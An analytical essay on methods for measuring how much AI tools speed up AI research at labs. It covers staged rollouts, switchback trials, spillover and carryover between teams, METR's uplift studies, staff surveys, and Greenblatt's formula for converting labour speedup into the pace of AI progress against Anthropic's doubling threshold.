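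A larger experiment began in August 2025, with 57 developers (ten of them from the earlier one) and over 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from the data.

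Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

An experiment can greatly understate the time AI saves if a developer withholds even one task in ten. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, or by 25%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the experiment shows a saving of only 10%.

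This had already happened at least to some extent in the earlier experiment. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks that were hard to describe in advance.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. AI reduced the time taken by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled these high-gain cases, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speed-up, but the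 true saving could still be higher, because AI may have saved more time on the missing tasks than on any of the tasks in the data.

### When one person's tasks affect one another

METR also found that some developers couldn't easily report how long a task took, because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. This is partly a timekeeping problem, but it can also be interference between one person's tasks rather than between teams.

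A researcher might have two tasks that would each take four hours without AI. A random draw allows AI for task A but not for task B. The AI agent needs one hour of the researcher's attention for task A and then runs alone for three hours while the researcher works on task B.

| How the day goes | Hours recorded for A | Hours recorded for B | Apparent saving | Actual saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
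| The researcher counts the agent's running time | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| The researcher counts only their own time | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, but checking on the agent slows down B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Better timekeeping fixes the error in the top row but not the one in the bottom row, where B takes an hour longer because the researcher is using AI for A. The time spent on a task without AI then no longer measures how long tasks would take if AI were unavailable.

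Interference can also make AI look less useful than it is. A researcher who is allowed to use AI for every task can run several agents at once. If a coin toss for each task decides whether AI is allowed, the next three tasks will all allow it only one time in eight, so the researcher can rarely run several agents at once.

An analysis by METR (2026) suggests that AI may save people more time when they run several agents in parallel. It covers 5,305 transcripts of seven METR technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The staff member with the largest estimated saving, about 13-fold, ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR concludes that its earlier experiment, in which developers did one task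 at a time, may have understated what AI can do. But with only seven people, the analysis can't show that running more agents caused the savings. METR also considers the estimated savings a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain, partly because people use agents for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

A lab could reduce this interference by randomising whole days instead of tasks and counting everything a researcher finishes in a day. It would then have fewer units to compare, and work begun with an agent on Monday could still make Tuesday more productive.

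### Giving everyone the same task

Another solution is to choose the task for the participants, so that they can't withhold tasks where AI helps most. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this approach. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

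Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI. The comparison is also close to the one in a staged rollout, where waiting teams usually have an older tool. If participants work separately, little spillover distorts the result, but the result also leaves out the benefits of spillover. A fixed task therefore measures a model's effect on a person working alone, on a problem that somebody has already chosen and defined.

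Such studies are cheap for an AI developer. The post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing one new model on 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research.

### Switching the whole lab on and off

To include spillover in the estimate, a lab can run a switchback experiment, giving the agent to everyone in some weeks and to nobody in others. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way of setting fares. If only some drivers get the new fares, their behaviour changes what the other drivers earn. The company therefore treats the whole city as one unit and randomly chooses which fares apply in each period.

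In a switchback, the analyst would compare weeks when everyone in the lab has the agent with weeks when nobody does. All teams have the same access in any given week, so early teams can't take processors from waiting ones. In the earlier example, the pool of processors was full and the early teams appeared 50% more productive. With a switchback, the lab would complete the same number of experiments in both kinds of week, and the comparison would correctly show no gain. A switchback also captures any other spillover that appears and disappears within a period, even if it reaches every team equally.

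A switchback gives a lab only a small number of random draws, however many people work there. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes the general point that a switchback can produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments. The ride-hailing company could fit 336 one-hour periods into two weeks, while a lab that switched weekly would need more than six years to get as many.

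An eight-week trial with four weeks of each kind has the same minimum p-value as a trial with eight divisions, 2.9%. If the lab's weekly output varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10%, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 24% or more. Longer periods make this worse because fewer fit into a trial. A 24-week trial can have 24 one-week periods but only six four-week periods, which is too few for any result to reach the 5% level.

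A lab could get more random draws by giving each division its own switching schedule, as *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) proposes for items on an online platform. But some divisions would then have the agent while others did not, and spillover between them would again distort the comparison.

### What remains after the switch

Longer periods are preferable because of carryover, the effect of one period's treatment on the next period's results. Scientists faced this problem long before software companies did, in experiments that alternated dairy cows' diets to measure milk production. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, describe a modern example in which a ride-hailing company alternates two ways of matching drivers to passengers. One always sends the nearest driver, while the other keeps drivers where the company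 will soon need them. Just after a switch, the nearest-driver rule does unusually well because the other rule has left drivers in good positions, so the comparison can greatly understate the benefit of planning ahead.

A lab's first days without the agent would benefit in the same way from experiments the agent had already prepared. The usual remedy is a burn-in period, in which the data from just after each switch are discarded. If half of the leftover work clears every two days, only an eighth remains after six days. Hu and Wager prove that, in the systems they study, a standard switchback would have to run at least eight times as long to halve its error. With well-chosen burn-in periods, it would have to run only a little more than four times as long.

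Hu and Wager's proof assumes that the effects of past treatment fade exponentially, which they note excludes effects that accumulate or persist. Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover ends after a fixed number of periods. That is reasonable for surge pricing, whose effects typically last an hour or two, but improvements to shared code can last for years.

The earlier example of shared code illustrates the problem. In a month with the agent, each team completes 20 more experiments, and the 40 teams also make improvements that permanently raise every team's output by 4 experiments. The table shows one possible schedule.

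| Month | Agent | Output per team with switching | Output if the agent is always on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | On | 124 | 124 |
| 2 | Off | 104 | 128 |
| 3 | On | 128 | 132 |
| 4 | Off | 108 | 136 |
| 5 | On | 132 | 140 |
| 6 | Off | 112 | 144 |

The switchback gives an effect of 20, the difference between average output of 128 with the agent on and 108 with it off. But the true effect is 34, because average output would be 134 if the agent were on for all six months and 100 if the lab had never had it. A burn-in period wouldn't help, because the improvements are as useful at the end of an off month as at the beginning. Output in the off months rises from 104 to 112, which suggests that something is accumulating, but new chips or better staff could produce the same rise.

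Skills can persist too. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support staff whose AI assistant suggested replies during chats. When the assistant went down, staff who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions. Researchers who learn from an agent would also do better in the weeks without it, so a switchback would understate how much the agent helped them. If they instead got out of practice at coding by hand, the switchback would overstate the benefit.

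### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, a US export control directive created something close to a switchback. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, but the directive suspended all customers' access from 12 June to 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 before the suspension and compared them with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

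The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (interval −1.4 to +4.3). The developers did not slow down during the suspension either. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

This is weak evidence about how useful the model is, since most of the developers moved to Opus 4.8. The merge rate also had little room to rise. Before the release, the developers merged about 93% of their pull requests within a week, and in a sample that Hua examined, authors had merged 95% of the merged requests themselves. The study is more useful as a preview of the difficulties a lab would face.

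Before the suspension, 82% of the developers' pull requests named Fable 5. The share fell to 1% during the suspension and recovered to only 27% afterwards. A lab that switches its agent off and on again may also find that use only partly recovers, and its later periods with the agent would then test a different pattern of use from the first.

Hua excluded the days just after each switch because new pull requests might contain code written earlier. This works like a burn-in period, but it removes only the spillover from unfinished work. Merged code and new habits would remain, though developers who had used Fable 5 for only three days probably hadn't accumulated much of either.

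Spillover was also possible. Hua notes that the developers who moved to Opus 4.8 could have slowed the model down for people already using it. The comparison would miss a slowdown that affected everyone equally.

### Separate processors and separate code

A lab that wants both groups to work at the same time can instead separate the resources they share. Companies that run online advertising markets do this with advertisers' budgets. If a new system makes ads more effective for some users, advertisers spend more on those users and have less left for the rest. In a budget-split experiment, the company divides users into two groups and gives each group its own share of every advertiser's budget.

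A lab can split its processors in the same way. Fixed quotas for each team leave processors idle, so it is less wasteful to give the early teams one half of the pool and the waiting teams the other, and let teams borrow freely within their own half. In the example, each team had a quota of 100 experiments, normally used 80 and wanted 120 with the agent. With the pool split, the early teams could not borrow from the waiting teams, so they would complete 100 each. The comparison would show a gain of 20 experiments per team, which is the full-rollout effect.

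The computing the agents use must also come out of the early teams' half. If the agents run on a separate pool, the experiment leaves out the extra demand for computing that a full rollout would bring.

Splitting the lab's processors into two equal pools can make jobs take longer. In the single-machine queue, a lab that submits 8 jobs a day to a machine that can complete 10 waits half a day for each result. If it splits those jobs evenly between two machines that can each complete 5 a day, it waits a full day. Jobs that need more than half of the lab's processors also can't run until the trial ends.

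Separating the code takes more work. Both groups start with identical copies of the repository, and each group's changes go only into its own copy. The waiting teams then don't benefit from improvements that the early teams make with the agent, or suffer from its mistakes. Somebody would have to add important security fixes to both copies and combine the two at the end. Freezing the waiting teams' copy would be simpler, but they would also miss improvements that people would have made without the agent.

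Separating shared resources also shrinks the benefit that the lab wants to measure. Suppose that each month, each team with the agent makes improvements that add 0.1 experiments to every team's monthly output. After six months, 40 teams add 24 experiments to each team's monthly output. Twenty early teams working in a separate copy add only 12, because half as many teams are making improvements they can use. The full-rollout effect in the sixth month is 44 experiments per team (the direct gain of 20, plus 24), but the comparison gives 32 (20 plus 12).

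Neither kind of separation stops conversation. The lab can hold separate meetings and restrict who reads which reports, but people will still talk to friends in the other group.

### A trial with parallel teams

The most complete separation is to give several isolated teams the same project and let only some of them use the new agent. A lab of 1,000 people might run such a trial as follows:

- **Size:** 60 researchers in 12 teams of five. A random draw gives six teams the new agent, and the other six keep the current tool. Twelve teams are just enough for a result to reach the 0.5% significance level.
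- **Duration:** eight weeks.
- **Project:** reduce the computing power needed to train a small language model to a set test score.
- **Resources:** each team gets its own copy of the code and 64 GPUs, which must also run its agents if the lab hosts them.
- **Outcome:** colleagues who don't know which teams had the new agent rerun each team's best method and measure how much computing power it needs.
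- **Cost:** about $7 million. At $200 an hour, the rate implied by the estimate of $10,000 for 50 hours, the researchers' time costs $3.8 million. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the processors cost another $3.1 million.

The trial would detect only large effects. If results typically differ by about a third between teams with the same tool, the lab could reliably detect a 1.7-fold gain in the efficiency of teams' final methods from the new agent, but not a 1.2-fold gain. Adding teams would make smaller effects detectable, but each extra team would cost almost $600,000.

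The isolated teams would resemble the whole lab in one important way, because their processors are limited. A team that uses the agent to run more experiments delays its own work, much as teams across the lab would delay one another after a full rollout. The resemblance would otherwise be weak, since a team of five gets no new tools from other teams, hears no outside results and finishes before tangled code has had long to cause trouble. A single score also suits this project better than most research, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The trial would therefore be most informative in a lab where computing capacity is the main constraint, and least informative where most of the benefit comes from code that teams write for one another.

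Even if the teams were completely isolated, the trial would compare the new agent with what people already have, not with a lab without AI. All 12 teams would start with code that AI had helped write and habits learned from earlier tools.

### Refusal to work without AI

All of these designs require somebody to work without the tool, and many people no longer want to. METR had this problem even though it paid developers to work on tasks they chose themselves. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

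Closing people's accounts doesn't make them work as they would if the agent did not exist. In a task-level experiment, researchers can withhold tasks from the experiment or never finish the ones they must do by hand. In a switchback, they can postpone tedious coding until the agent returns, as waiting teams might in a staged rollout. They can also use an outside AI service that the lab's logs don't record. Bojinov and colleagues assume full compliance, so their method doesn't correct for this. In a trial with separate teams, the researchers who value the agent most may refuse to join unless they are sure to get it, which would leave out the people whose work would change most.

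The more useful a tool is, the more output a lab loses by withholding it. If an agent doubles output, a lab that goes without it for four weeks out of eight loses a quarter of what it could have produced over the eight weeks. A lab that expected the agent to help this much would be reluctant to run the trial.

METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It also considers giving each developer AI for all tasks or for none, which would prevent people from withholding particular tasks. But more developers might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but people can misjudge its effect badly. Participants in METR's early 2025 trial believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%.

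People are more willing to work with an older model than with no model at all, as in METR's fixed-task pilot. A lab could test each new model against the one before and multiply the results. If three successive models make researchers 1.2, 1.3 and 1.15 times as productive, the combined gain is about 1.8-fold, assuming the gains multiply. The errors multiply too, so if each estimate could be off by about 20% in either direction, the interval for the combined gain runs from about 1.3 to 2.5.

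## From a rollout estimate to a threshold on the pace of AI progress

A combined gain of 1.8-fold over three models means that a lab's researchers get 1.8 times as much done as they would with the tool they had three models ago. Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast AI improves relative to how fast it would improve if AI contributed nothing significant to the research.

The waiting teams in a rollout keep their older AI tools, so nobody in the comparison works without AI. If the oldest of those tools had already doubled what researchers got done, a measured gain of 1.8-fold would mean a total gain of 3.6-fold over working without AI. Few researchers would now agree to work without AI for long enough to measure that earlier gain.

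The pace of a company's progress also depends on what its teams gain and lose through one another, so even a perfect estimate of the direct effect is incomplete. In the example lab, the comparison implies that the agent raises average output by 20%, from 104 experiments per team to 125. If exposure is one half and b is 10, a full rollout actually raises it by 31%, from 99 to 130. A lab that made the same error with three models in a row would report a 1.8-fold gain when the true gain was about 2.3-fold.

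Even the full-rollout effect measures research output, not AI progress. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic expects that staff or output per hour would have to far more than double to double the rate of progress, if other inputs stayed the same.

### Converting faster work into faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt suggests how much more in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, also from April 2026. The conversion starts from a quantity called serial labour acceleration. Suppose a company would be equally productive if it gave up AI and all its staff instead did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Its serial labour acceleration is then 4. Greenblatt's formula is:

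research progress = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computing for experiments)^0.45

The exponents add up to one because doubling both the speed of the staff and the computing available for experiments should double the pace of research. If the staff work four times as fast but have the same computing, research is only 4^0.55 = 2.14 times as fast.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this kind of research and the other third to larger training runs. Assuming these runs keep growing at the same rate, overall progress is ⅔ × 2.14 + ⅓ = 1.76 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain, and Greenblatt also considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the resulting pace of AI progress, assuming no extra computing power.

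| Labour speedup | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 5.3 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 2.48 |

The first row is Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Anthropic in April 2026. Doubling the pace of AI progress takes a labour speedup of 5.3 with the central exponent, 3.7 with the highest and 21 with the lowest. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for speedups below about 30. Beyond that, a shortage of computing power might limit progress much more than the formula implies.

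Anthropic's staff had reported a productivity gain of about 4x, and its system card estimates that doubling overall progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40x. At a labour speedup of 40x, Greenblatt's central formula instead gives progress 5.4 times as fast. For the formula to give only a doubling, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25, just below the range Greenblatt considers plausible. Greenblatt reports that another published model, from the AI Futures Project, requires a speedup of around 8x for a doubling.

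Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell which assumption causes the disagreement. The two sides may also mean different things by productivity. If Anthropic's staff were describing how much faster they finish certain tasks, their answer of 4 could correspond to a much smaller speedup in their work overall. Greenblatt allows that Anthropic may expect progress to double by the time its survey answers reach 40.

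### How errors carry through

The conversion shrinks errors in the labour speedup. With the central exponent, a 10% error in the speedup changes the estimated pace of progress by only about 4%. But there are sources of error besides the rollout. The table starts by assuming that the oldest tool doubled researchers' speed, that three later models added another 1.8-fold, and that the exponent is 0.55, then changes one assumption at a time.

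| What changes | Pace of AI progress |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.68 |
| Gain from the three later models is between 1.3 and 2.5 | 1.46 to 1.95 |
| All three comparisons missed as much spillover as in the example lab | 1.89 |
| Gain from the oldest tool is between 1.5 and 3 | 1.48 to 2.02 |
| Labour exponent is between 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.31 to 1.97 |

Larger or better-designed rollouts could narrow the second row and correct some of the error in the third, but they can't affect the last two rows, which are at least as wide. If two of the assumptions are too low at once, the lab could easily be past a doubling while its best estimate is 1.68.

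How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. In a passage of the August 2026 Risk Report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic calls the doubling a potential early warning. Its greatest fear is self-reinforcing growth that produces the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold scale-up within a year. A developer that wants an early warning has reason to act on an estimate of 1.68 whose plausible range includes 2, instead of waiting for proof that it has crossed the threshold.

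### Which spillovers to count

The formula treats labour and computing separately, so a lab has to decide where each kind of spillover belongs. Better shared code, useful results and help from colleagues belong in the labour speedup because they let people do more in an hour. Competition for processors doesn't belong there, because the exponents already allow for limited computing.

In the earlier example with a full pool of processors, early teams completed 50% more experiments than waiting teams, although a full rollout would not increase the total. The 50% is therefore a badly wrong estimate of the full-rollout effect, but it is about right as a labour speedup because it reflects how much faster the early teams could get experiments ready. With a labour speedup of 1.5 and no extra computing, research progresses 1.25 times as fast. If a lab instead used the full-rollout gain of zero as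 the labour speedup, it would count the shortage of processors twice.

The lab runs no more experiments than before, so the formula assumes that the extra 25% comes from faster researchers making better use of the same processors, for example by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If they can't, the labour exponent for that lab is close to zero. If the agents themselves take up 20% of the processors, the computing term falls to 0.8, and research is only 1.13 times as fast.

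When a developer's computing grows, its research can speed up by more than AI tools alone would explain. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that, by Greenblatt's formula, a labour speedup of about 3.5 doubles the pace of research. (The 5.3 in the table is higher because it refers to AI progress as a whole.) If the developer also had eight times as much computing after two years, its research would be about five times as fast, but AI tools would account for only a doubling. Anthropic's threshold concerns the part due to AI, although the public would experience the whole acceleration.

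### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the autonomy section of its Mythos Preview system card, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* do not report any randomised staged rollout of the companies' own tools. The closest published study is Microsoft's trial of Copilot, which had a fixed control group and tested a tool that only completed code.

Anthropic's most direct evidence is a March 2026 survey of 130 people from its research teams, reported in *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Work without any AI is the right baseline, and a rollout lacks it. But Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Greenblatt considers a serial labour acceleration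 of 4 very unlikely and believes that well-informed Anthropic staff would put it closer to 1.5.

One reason for caution is that an organisation's speedup isn't the average of its members' speedups, as a commenter points out under *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* on the forum LessWrong. For example, two people might each spend a week on a project, one after the other. If AI makes the first seven times as fast and doesn't help the second, their average speedup is 4. But the second person still needs a full week, so the project finishes only 1.75 times as fast. Someone replying in the same discussion accepts the point but doubts that it is the main reason for Anthropic's high figure.

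Another reason is that people's answers differ widely. The discussion also quotes an earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6, in which 16 people reported productivity gains from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. A single answer of 700% accounts for 44 percentage points of that mean.

METR objected to how much weight Anthropic put on surveys like this. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its judgement of the model's capabilities primarily on a survey of 16 staff. METR thought the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse answer options, the way Anthropic framed the survey and how hard it is for people to judge AI's effects. Anthropic had also counted a missing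 answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and because there were no public reports that the model had automated a key field.

### Asking better questions

METR has tried to improve on such surveys. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, most of them outside the large AI companies, how much longer their recent tasks would have taken without AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed but only 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the wording.

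The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken two weeks by hand, which is a large speedup on that task even if the dashboard hardly helps the project. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI progress, although people find it harder to judge. Under Greenblatt's central formula, a labour speedup of 3 would raise the pace of AI progress to 1.55, and a speedup of 1.4 would raise it to 1.14, so the wording of the question alone could change the conclusion.

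Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. It could check the public output of two, and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in METR's early 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

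METR and Greenblatt still want AI companies to run more surveys. Greenblatt argues that the views of staff and managers are among the best evidence available about an unreleased model, because outsiders can otherwise only extrapolate from earlier models. METR adds that surveys are cheap and can cover questions that would be hard to study any other way. Greenblatt would prefer to survey employees who have thought hard about the definitions, even if they aren't a representative sample, while METR recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity.

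Managers who see several teams would probably also notice more of the spillover. A researcher on a waiting team may not know that tests run faster because another team used an agent to rewrite them, and an early team may not know whose jobs its extra experiments delayed. But nobody has tested whether managers' estimates are more accurate.

Interviews about the causes of progress have the same weakness. In April, Anthropic found that its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when it assumed the change began. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them make those gains. When staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different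 than they first seemed. Such interviews can establish who had an idea and who carried it out, but they are less likely to reveal that an experiment was possible only because somebody else had used AI to fix the infrastructure.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic also publishes a figure based on code output rather than opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

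In a July 2026 analysis, Kwa estimates what this implies about researchers' overall speed. In the simplest version, Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with code. Their total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Kwa shows that the answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and planning. If code is of little use without other work, researchers will shift their time away from coding. They might spend only 17% of their time on it, so to merge eight times as much code they must write it 23 times as fast. Their total output is then 2.75 times as high. If code can easily replace other work, they might spend 95% of their time coding, so they need to write code only 4.2 times as fast, and their total output is 3.07 times as high.

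The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the true increase is 4.4-fold and the estimate falls further, to between 1.84 and 2.08. People may also write code because it has become easy or fun, even if it adds little to their research.

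Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but other people at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. By Greenblatt's formula, 2.5 would make overall AI progress 1.44 times as fast. The estimate could be too low if AI also helps with work other than coding. A speedup of 1.3 on that work would raise the simplest figure from 2.83 to 3.22.

The code figure compares the whole company before and after AI agents arrived, rather than early teams with waiting teams, so it includes the extra code that people merged because colleagues had built better tools. But without a comparison group, it also includes the effects of everything else that changed after 2024.

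### Measurements a developer could add

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. One uses randomised trials to compare people without AI, AI systems alone and people with AI on the same research tasks. The people without AI would provide the comparison that a staged rollout lacks. Chan and colleagues consider such trials moderately feasible, but warn that they are expensive and that the result depends on the tasks and the participants' expertise. They don't propose a staged rollout or discuss spillover between teams, and a trial on set tasks would miss most of that spillover.

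Some of their other measures would replace guesses with data. Software that records how researchers divide their time could replace Kwa's assumption that they spent half of it coding, at least for future comparisons. Records of how computing is split between agents and experiments would show whether the computing term in Greenblatt's formula is rising or falling. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how much less computing AI systems need each year to reach the same test score. This reflects the pace of progress more closely than any count of experiments or lines of code, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to AI.

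A staged rollout could make the survey answers more useful by testing how much people exaggerate. Suppose early teams say that a new agent makes them 1.44 times as productive as the old one, but the comparison with waiting teams gives 1.2. The direct effect is the right check here, because people are describing what their own access does for them. The reported gain is the square of the measured one (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If people exaggerate their gain over working without AI in the same way, an answer of 4 means a true speedup of 2, and the estimated pace of AI progress falls from 1.76 to 1.31. The correction would be rough, because people may judge a tool they used last month more accurately than a way of working they gave up years ago.
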